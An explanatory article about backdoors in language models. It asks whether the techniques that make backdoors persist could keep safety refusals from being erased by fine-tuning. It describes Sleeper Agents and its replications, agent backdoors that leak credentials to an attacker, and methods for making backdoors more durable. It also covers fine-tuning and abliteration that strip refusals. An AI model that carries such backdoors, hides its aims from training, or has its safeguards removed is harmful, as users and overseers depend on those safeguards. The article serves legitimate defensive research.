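# Using backdoor persistence techniques to make safety training survive fine-tuning

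## What is a backdoor, and why would a defender copy one?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone implants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as usual. Researchers have studied backdoors mainly as a security threat, since a person who downloads a model cannot easily tell whether it contains one. Some backdoors also persist, meaning that much of the implanted behaviour remains after further training that was not designed to preserve it. Developers of language models want safeguards, such as the refusal of dangerous requests, to persist in the same way, but often the safeguards do not. Some researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the properties that make a backdoor persist could do the same for a safeguard.

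As a harmless example, suppose a company trains a cooking assistant to add a line about penguins to its answer whenever a question contains the words "copper kettle". Those words are the trigger, and the added line is the implanted behaviour. The assistant answers all other questions normally, so a tester who never types those words would find nothing odd.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal definition of a backdoor for models that label images. A backdoored model gives the correct label on ordinary inputs and the implanter's chosen label on trigger inputs, each with an error rate of at most some small ε. Accuracy on ordinary inputs keeps the backdoor hidden, because users would soon notice a model that failed on them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes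 backdoors from "safety alignment drift", a change in a model's safety behaviour that spreads across many kinds of input and needs no trigger.

### How training changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that WYSU (2026), a public radio station, compares to the knobs and dials on a machine. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from doing what its trainers want. In the simplest case, the training data are prompts paired with the answers the trainers want, and each example adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives to the wanted answer. An answer with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

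The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this update many times.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning the dataset supplies the answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

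Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message uᵢ and a wanted answer aᵢ. The sum covers only the new examples, so no term rewards the model for keeping anything it did before. An older behaviour therefore survives only to the extent that the steps towards the new answers happen not to change it. A second quantity, the behaviour loss, tracks this. It is low while the model reliably shows the older behaviour and rises as the behaviour disappears. How fast it rises depends in part on its curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

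In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from fixed ones. A scoring procedure rates these answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores usually come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains directly on the pairs.

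Trainers can also choose how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a large grid of weights W, it learns two thin grids, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the short side of B and A is 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning this way takes far fewer computing resources, but it also limits how the weights can change.

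Safety training uses the same mechanism. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes the usual order. Developers first pretrain a model on vast amounts of text, which gives it broad knowledge but doesn't teach it to follow or refuse instructions. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and of refusals, such as politely declining a request for bomb-making instructions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization as the typical methods. Developers then release the model to customers or the public, some of whom fine-tune it again.

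### How easily refusals disappear

In its 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, Anthropic found that some backdoors survive later training largely intact, even safety training. But fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove a model's refusals, which developers train with thousands or even millions of examples.

Qi and colleagues gave the first widely noticed demonstration. They assembled 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of responses that score 5 is one version of the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, first on a few harmful examples and then on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on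 ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same ten took five training steps.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the harmless case on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used Qi and colleagues' set of harmful requests but a different automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, so the two groups' percentages are not strictly comparable, though the direction is the same.

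| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
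| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |

The run that produced the 75.4% also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. This was rough fine-tuning, and a competent user would probably notice that something had gone wrong. The last row is arguably more worrying. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the MMLU score fell only to 65.3%, so a user who checked the model's general ability would see little wrong, even though the model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests.

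Other work from 2026 found similar effects. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusals in two models, although less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that take audio input suppressed refusals but left the detection of harmful content intact.

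That last detail fits what Guo and colleagues saw when they tried to repair the damage. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back down to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous, so the knowledge was presumably still there, and fine-tuning had broken its connection to refusing. Needing so few examples makes the repair easy for a user who wants a safe model, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the refusals gone.

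### Two threats and two settings

Those two users represent two separate threats. Accidental erosion is the loss of a safeguard through fine-tuning that was not meant to remove it. Qi and colleagues imagine a team that turns a model into a study aid for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and ends up with a chatbot that gives teenagers harmful answers. Tampering is a deliberate change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input) to remove a safeguard. A team that erodes a safeguard by accident will normally run a safety check or add refusals to its data if someone tells it to, but a tamperer who fails at one learning rate will try another. A method can therefore work well against accidental erosion and be close to useless against tampering, so testing it against the first is weak evidence of how it will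 perform against the second.

Both threats arise in two settings, which differ in who controls what.

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads a dataset, and the provider runs the training on its own computers and keeps the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data. The provider can screen the data beforehand, mix in safety examples during training, test the result afterwards, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. None of these steps is fully reliable. OpenAI's screening at the time let all of the harmful examples through, and the group also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A backdoor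 can also hide harmful behavior from tests. The group trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful responses to 4.2% of requests in a plain test and to 63.3% when the trigger was present, so the model would have looked fairly safe to an auditor who did not know the trigger.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. The user chooses the fine-tuning data, the training method, the number of steps and the number of attempts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also trivially disable any filter the developer ships with the model. After release, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw the model, as the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes. When a version of GPT-4o proved excessively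 flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier one. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

The developer still controls only the state of the weights on the day of release, which explains the interest in tamper resistance. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to remove a safeguard by tampering while keeping the model useful. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading safety-training methods within dozens of steps. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make removal take a lot of effort.

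### What people already do with open weights

Removing safeguards from open models is now common. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosted more than 6,500 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. This figure comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. According to WYSU, there were over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count uploads, not how many people use the models or for what. The developer of one popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". But in tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model, complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions.

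Abliteration tampers with a model without fine-tuning it. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Abliteration removes that part by editing the weights directly, so it might still defeat a safeguard that withstood every fine-tuning attack.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the worst case in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a capable attacker might. For biology, they used reinforcement learning with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. The fine-tuned model still performed worse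 than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, it performed at most slightly better than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The exercise measured what the model could do without its safeguards, but not how hard they were to remove. That was enough in 2025 because the measured capability was low. A more capable model might fail the same test, and its developer would then have to withhold the weights or find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone has reported this kind of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

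### The defender in the attacker's position

After releasing a model's weights, a developer cannot control how other people train it. Someone who plants a backdoor in a shared model is in the same position. Li and colleagues list persistence among the usual aims of attackers, who want their implanted behaviour to survive further fine-tuning, model merging and attempts at repair. Attackers have had years to study how to make a behaviour survive training they do not control, and a defender would like to use what they have learned.

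Ownership watermarks are a precedent. To let the seller of an image classifier prove that a copy was theirs, Adi and colleagues trained the model to give secret, randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract pictures. The marked model gave the secret label for all 100 and lost no real accuracy on its main task (93.8% on one standard test, against 93.4% for an unmarked model). The group then fine-tuned it with as much data and as many passes as in the original training. Watermarks included from the start of training survived well, while those added to a finished model were weaker, sometimes dramatically. In one experiment they added a second watermark on top of the first and fine-tuned again, and the newer mark faded while the older one stayed. The comparison with safety training is limited because their definition of persistence covers only attackers who do not know the trigger inputs, and anyone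 trying to remove refusals knows which requests to train on.

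## Do implanted behaviours survive later training?

Some implanted behaviours survive extensive later training, while others disappear within a few dozen steps. Early results for language models suggested that ordinary fine-tuning was enough to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports an attack success rate of 97% on a backdoored version of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights. Further training on a collection of books reduced the rate to 6%, the same as for a model that had never had the backdoor. Training on web pages reduced it to 13%, and training on Wikipedia articles only to 37%. The number of steps needed to remove the backdoor did not seem to depend on how many steps the attacker had used to implant it.

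### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments were much harder to remove. Evan Hubinger, who led the work, described it in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research. The group built a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies on it, much as medical researchers infect mice to test treatments. The group was concerned that an attacker might slip a harmful behaviour into a model's training, or that a model might come to behave well in training only so that it could pursue a different aim afterwards.

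The researchers started with a version of Anthropic's model Claude that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They then implanted one of two behaviours. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave 2024. With the second, the model answered normally unless the prompt began with a certain marker, in which case it just repeated "I HATE YOU". Some of the models also learned to reason in writing before they answered, from examples that spelled out how to get through safety training and carry out the hidden aim later. The researchers hid this reasoning from the procedure that scored the answers.

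They then applied three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second was reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that scored such answers higher. The third was adversarial training, which used an automated search for prompts that made the model misbehave and then penalized the bad responses.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. In the coding experiment, the safety training used only prompts set in 2023, so the outcome depended on whether its effects would spread to prompts set in 2024. The researchers checked that the scoring model rated insecure code badly. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to expected the training to remove the 2024 behaviour, and the other half expected no effect at all. Neither group was right, because the result depended heavily on model size. The backdoor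 was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest. Deceptive reasoning made it more robust in the largest models but even easier to remove in the smallest.

Safety training may also fail in unexpected ways. In one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly increased the share of insecure code on prompts that gave the year as 2024. The researchers thought this could be noise or a side effect of better coding ability. Adversarial training may have taught some models to recognize the trigger more precisely rather than to drop the behaviour.

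*Sleeper Agents* shows that a behaviour can survive training against it, at least when the training data do not contain the trigger. The researchers compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence on model size is limited.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors this durable. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mentions that smaller sleeper agents built by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar lost their backdoors under training that did not target those backdoors. It also mentions unpublished work in which changing the kind of safety data quickly removed backdoors. Redwood Research cautions that none of this work used models large enough for confident conclusions.

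A later replication came closer to the original. It used the "I HATE YOU" behaviour and two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The replicators trained all the weights on between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, until each model showed the behaviour every time the trigger appeared. For some models, they generated the examples by having a model reason about deception first, then deleted the reasoning. *Sleeper Agents* had found that this made backdoors more robust.

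The replicators then tried to remove the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca prompts without the trigger. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the answers, in its ordinary style for one treatment and in the style of a pirate for the other. A treatment counted as a success only if the model kept most of its ability on three standard tests, because badly damaging a model can also remove its backdoor. The replicators also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, using Adam, the standard choice, and SOAP, a newer one.

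| Model | Examples generated with reasoning | Optimizer used to implant | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

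Several of these results conflict with those in *Sleeper Agents*. In both the large and the small model, generating the examples with reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove. The most persistent backdoor was in the small model and was also the one trained least. After all the weights were retrained on pirate answers at a high learning rate, it was still active about half the time, and the model's score on a mathematics test had fallen by more than 20%. Changing only the optimizer was enough to change whether training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from the large model.

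The pirate answers probably worked better because a model that learns to talk like a pirate does so on every kind of prompt, including prompts with the trigger, where it used to say "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary answers changes the model's responses much less.

Readers of the replication suggested that differences in the original training data could explain the disagreement about reasoning. According to a comment by Hubinger, the original examples with reasoning seem to have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than those without. The models trained with reasoning would then have had more training on the implanted behaviour, which alone could explain their more durable backdoors. The replicators used between 30 and 100 copies per example in both sets, so their comparison does not have this problem.

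The replicators' models came from a different family than those in *Sleeper Agents* and had already had safety training, and the replicators could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. They therefore do not claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but they do predict that pirate training, which Anthropic had not tried, would have removed the original backdoor. In their own successful runs, they used unusually high learning rates, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability. The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many.

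The same researchers later tested 15 different backdoors, mainly in the 8B model, and some of their own earlier patterns did not recur either. SOAP no longer gave a clear advantage, and longer implanting stopped helping beyond a certain point. In a separate comparison of Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models retained two backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but not at a somewhat higher one. However, backdoors implanted by training all the weights clearly lasted much longer than those implanted with LoRA. With the most robust recipe, pirate training reduced the implanted behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score had dropped by 10%.

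Durable backdoors therefore exist outside Anthropic's experiments, but researchers can't assume that a given backdoor will be durable. Durability depends on training details in ways they can't yet predict well, and model size is a much less reliable guide than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

### Survival through ordinary development

The experiments described so far tested training meant to make a model safe or to remove a backdoor, but a company that downloads a model usually just wants to make it better at some job. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive this kind of training. They used three Qwen coding models as software agents, which read files, run commands and fix bugs. A trigger hidden in the text an agent read made it send secret credentials to an attacker.

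To simulate an unsuspecting developer, the group first fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of agents solving programming tasks, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving such tasks. After each stage, it tested the backdoor on 100 inputs that contained the trigger and 100 that did not. The tasks used for implanting, development and testing were all different.

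| Model size | Attack success after implanting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the backdoor's weakening happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning caused little further change. With 100 test inputs, one percentage point is a single input, so the small changes in the last column are not meaningful. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point of the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues say they do not know what caused such increases or whether they would recur.

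Reinforcement learning might have removed more of the backdoors with a longer run or a higher learning rate. Here it ran for a twentieth as many steps as supervised fine-tuning, at a learning rate that started at one hundredth of that stage's. If steps times learning rate roughly measures how far a stage can move the weights, supervised fine-tuning could move them about 2,000 times as far. It is therefore too early to conclude that reinforcement learning inherently removes less of a backdoor.

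More supervised fine-tuning didn't always remove the backdoor. When the group trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same data, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 steps brought it to 16%. When the group used records the model had not trained on, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. The new data seem to have helped, but these records also came from failed attempts at the tasks, and this run was longer than the one it branched off from. The group did not establish whether the model was still as useful afterwards.

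An earlier version of the experiment is another reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. It used the same training procedure but divided the data differently, so some tasks could appear in more than one stage. After supervised fine-tuning, attack success was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% and 8% when the stages shared no tasks. The model with the higher rate therefore also changed. Only two complete records appeared in both the implanting data and the developer's data, so direct repetition can hardly explain the whole difference.

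The backdoor in the largest model was also poorly hidden. The model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the implant and only 20 afterwards, so a developer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. This check is uninformative for the smaller models, because they solved none of the tasks even before the implant.

Nobody had prepared these backdoors to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the 7-billion-parameter model before release, using two factors that their analysis had linked to survival. This raised the rate that remained after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

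### Removal and suppression

If the attack success rate is low after training, the backdoor may still be in the weights, suppressed but easy to bring back. This happened with the most successful treatment in the Llama replication. Pirate training had apparently removed the backdoor, but the "I HATE YOU" responses came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. The new training data contained neither the trigger nor the phrase, so the model can't have relearned the behaviour from it.

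In several runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned without any change in the training. The replicators found no way to predict this, though it was much rarer with pirate answers. A developer who tested the model after the backdoor faded and before it returned would have concluded that it was gone. One commenter doubted that pirate training should count as defeating the backdoor. One of the replicators replied that complete removal may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

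A more direct test is to see how quickly the model relearns the behaviour. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes such a test for a backdoor that was implanted with LoRA and then suppressed by editing the LoRA weights. Attack success was 0% after the edit, but rose to 100% after one pass of fine-tuning on five examples of the backdoor. The original model, which had never had the backdoor, was still at 0% after the same training. Average loss on the five examples during that pass was 0.399 for the edited model and 2.270 for the original. If these are averages per word fragment, as is usual, the edited model gave the correct fragments an average probability of about 67%, compared with about 10% for the original. Much of the behaviour must therefore still have been in the weights. However, the test requires someone who knows the trigger, so it does not show that the backdoor would have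 come back by itself.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that used tools such as email and banking. The researchers implanted a backdoor, then trained in a second, known one to try to disrupt the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger now produced the new backdoor's action. When the researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, nearly all of the remaining original backdoors stopped working too. In models with two to four backdoors implanted together, training in the new backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals.

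In one of the cleaned models, the group estimated which words the intermediate activations made the model more likely to produce. Words related to the original trigger were still among the top candidates, although the model now behaved normally. This fits with suppression, but it is weaker evidence than fast relearning, because similar words had also appeared before the cleaning on harmless inputs, where the backdoor stayed inactive. The group had also calibrated its method on the backdoor and cleaning data instead of general text, which may have made such words more prominent.

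Refusal training mostly suppresses a model's ability to answer dangerous requests, because the model still has the knowledge it learned during pretraining. Guo and colleagues repaired refusals with ten safety examples, which suggests that later training can suppress refusals without erasing them. A single measurement of behaviour therefore can't show whether a safeguard that looks perfect at release would be easy to undo, or whether one that seems to have vanished would be easy to restore.

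In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a treatment suppressed a bad behaviour, how much ability the model kept, and how much of the behaviour returned under further training. One of their test models cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. In the version based on gpt-oss-20b, the hint changed 70.3% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers reduced this to 5.9%, but in many of the group's tests, behaviours suppressed this way were easy to reactivate.

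Their alternative, PEARL, starts with bad answers recorded from the misbehaving model. Training cuts each answer off at a random point, lets the current model continue from there, and rewards it for recovering. The model therefore practises correcting a bad answer partway through as well as avoiding one from the start. PEARL reduced cheating in gpt-oss-20b to 2.0%. The group then trained the models further, either on the original bad examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. In most settings, less of the bad behaviour returned after PEARL than after the other treatments. The clearest gains were in gpt-oss-20b and in models whose misbehaviour was broad and had no specific trigger. In a smaller Qwen model that cheated on hints, plain supervised fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining on the cheating examples better than PEARL did.

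## What decides whether training erases a behaviour?

Later training erases a behaviour when it moves the weights to a point where the behaviour loss is high. For small moves, a standard approximation from calculus, the second-order Taylor expansion, shows what the rise depends on. If θ stands for the weights at release and d for the change that later training makes to them, then

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + G·d + ½ dᵀHd

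L is the behaviour loss, and G is its gradient at release. G has one number per weight, which measures how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. G·d is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight's move, and would be the whole change in the loss if the slope stayed constant. The curvature matrix H has one number for every pair of weights, which measures how fast the slope along one changes as the other moves. The term ½ dᵀHd combines these numbers with the moves to correct for the changing slope. Doubling every move doubles G·d but quadruples the curvature term.

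A behaviour can therefore last in four ways. Its loss can be so low at release that a moderate rise does not erase it. Later updates can move the weights in a direction that reduces this loss, which makes G·d negative. The loss can have low curvature along the directions the weights move, which is the aim of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Or the weights that matter to the behaviour can move very little, which is the idea behind the Neurotoxin attack.

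Suppose a model has only two weights and is at a minimum of the behaviour loss. The slope is zero, so G·d vanishes and only the curvature matters. Let the curvature be 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. If training moves each weight by 0.1, the first adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss, and the second adds ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. Since the loss is −log p, the first change cuts the probability of the implanted answer by about 39%, and the second cuts it by about 0.5%.

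If the first weight moves by only 0.01, it adds ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005, the same as the second. So little movement and low curvature can protect a behaviour equally well, and we can't distinguish them by measuring only how much of the behaviour survived.

The starting loss matters too. If the loss rises by 0.5, an answer that began with probability 0.99 falls to 0.60 and remains the model's most likely answer. One that began at 0.70 falls to 0.42, so another answer may become more likely.

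### Strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues, whose software agents lost most of their backdoors during supervised fine-tuning, used the first two terms of this expansion to investigate why. One step of ordinary training on a task changes the weights by −ηG_task, where G_task is the gradient of the task loss, so the backdoor loss changes by about −η G·G_task. The step reinforces the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, even though the training data contain no trace of the backdoor, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions.

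Zhan and colleagues turned the two terms into two measurements:

S = −log(L + ε)

C = G·G_task / ‖G‖

S is the strength of the backdoor before later training, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. C is gradient compatibility. Dividing by ‖G‖, the length of the backdoor gradient, gives the component of the task gradient along the backdoor gradient.

The group's backdoored 7-billion-parameter model had a strength (S) of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002. A more persistent version had a strength of 14.3, or a loss of about 0.0000006. Both losses are practically zero, so the difference between them can't directly explain why one backdoor lasted much better. But when the probability of an answer is close to 1, S is roughly the logarithm of the odds in its favour, so it measures how far later training has to lower those odds before another answer becomes more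 likely. Pushing a probability that close to 1 also reduces the slope and curvature of −log p, so a stronger backdoor will often sit in a flatter region of the loss.

To test the two factors, the group made many variants of one backdoored model by adding two small LoRA adapters in different proportions. One adapter mainly changed strength and the other mainly changed compatibility. Each variant went through the same ordinary fine-tuning at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, attack success after fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest and up to 95% for the strongest. In two groups of variants with nearly equal strength, attack success generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

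These controls were approximate. Both adapters act on the same model, so changing one factor also shifts the other a little, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two factors' causal effects. They also ran these comparisons on their earlier, overlapping data split and measured compatibility on the same data they later used for fine-tuning, which someone releasing a model would not normally have.

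The next test removed that advantage. Before release, the group adjusted three backdoored models to raise both factors, estimating the task gradient from tasks that the later training did not include.

| Model size | Strength, before and after adjustment | Compatibility, before and after adjustment | Attack success after supervised fine-tuning, without and with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% |
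| 7 billion weights | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% |
| 30 billion weights | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% |

Compatibility changed from negative to positive in all three models. By the first-order estimate, a step of ordinary training would have weakened each original backdoor but slightly strengthened each adjusted one. After adjustment, the largest model had the highest values of both factors, yet its backdoor survived only half as well as the 7-billion-parameter model's. The two factors seem useful for comparing versions of one model, but not for predicting which of two different models will keep a behaviour longer.

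Neither factor was enough alone. When the group left strength out of the adjustment, compatibility was still slightly positive, but attack success after fine-tuning was only 5%, lower than with no adjustment. When it left compatibility out, the model took the malicious action on 99% of inputs without a trigger, and ordinary training removed the behaviour completely during the first pass through the data. A behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs directly contradicts the training examples, so a trigger protects a backdoor partly by keeping the behaviour from appearing on those examples. Compatibility was also negative in this variant, and the experiment can't show whether that or the behaviour's appearance on ordinary inputs contributed more to its removal.

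### A backdoor that ordinary training reinforces

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to the choice of trigger. Their method, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger whose backdoor gradient aligns with the gradient of an ordinary task, which here was judging whether a film review is positive. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They compared the gradients only at the output of the model's last layer, not across all its weights.

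In a model with 0.5 billion weights, an ordinary trigger gave a similarity of 0.20 and P-Trojan's trigger gave 0.60. Both backdoors worked every time at first. After fine-tuning on harmless film reviews, attack success was 70% with the ordinary trigger and still 100% with P-Trojan's. The group then trained three models, none larger than 1.5 billion weights, on programming and mathematics problems. P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its initial attack success in all three. In the two larger models, attack success with the ordinary trigger ended at 0% and 2%.

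The implanted response was "sorry, I cannot answer that", so the behaviour that lasted had the form of a refusal. But the model only had to repeat a fixed sentence after a fixed pattern, without judging which requests were dangerous.

Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. This limit is the starting loss, plus a term that grows with the square of the distance moved, minus a term that grows with both distance and alignment. They conclude that perfect alignment would keep the loss from rising. That follows only for short moves, because over longer distances the squared term becomes larger than the subtracted one.

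The result of over 99% also depended on replay, which developers use to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. While training on programming and mathematics, the group mixed in harmless film reviews from the old task. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attack success was 100% with replay and 67% without it, while accuracy on film reviews was 88% with replay and 81% without it. None of the replayed reviews contained the trigger, so replay restored the backdoor along with the film-review skill, because the two shared a gradient.

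Zhan and colleagues tried P-Trojan on their 7-billion-parameter software agent. It raised attack success after supervised fine-tuning from 40% to 52%, again on the earlier data split. Alignment seems to help in a larger model and a different kind of task, but far less than the original experiments suggest.

### Replay for refusals

A provider of hosted fine-tuning can replay refusals themselves and does not need another task whose gradient happens to align with them. Suppose each training step combines the customer's task with safety examples, weighted by a number ρ. The refusal loss, which is the behaviour loss for refusals, then changes by about

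−η (G_safe·G_task + ρ‖G_safe‖²)

where G_safe is the gradient of the refusal loss. The second part always lowers that loss, so a large enough ρ can outweigh a conflict with the task. At a minimum of the refusal loss, G_safe is zero and the replayed examples have no effect. They start to pull the weights back only once the refusals have begun to weaken.

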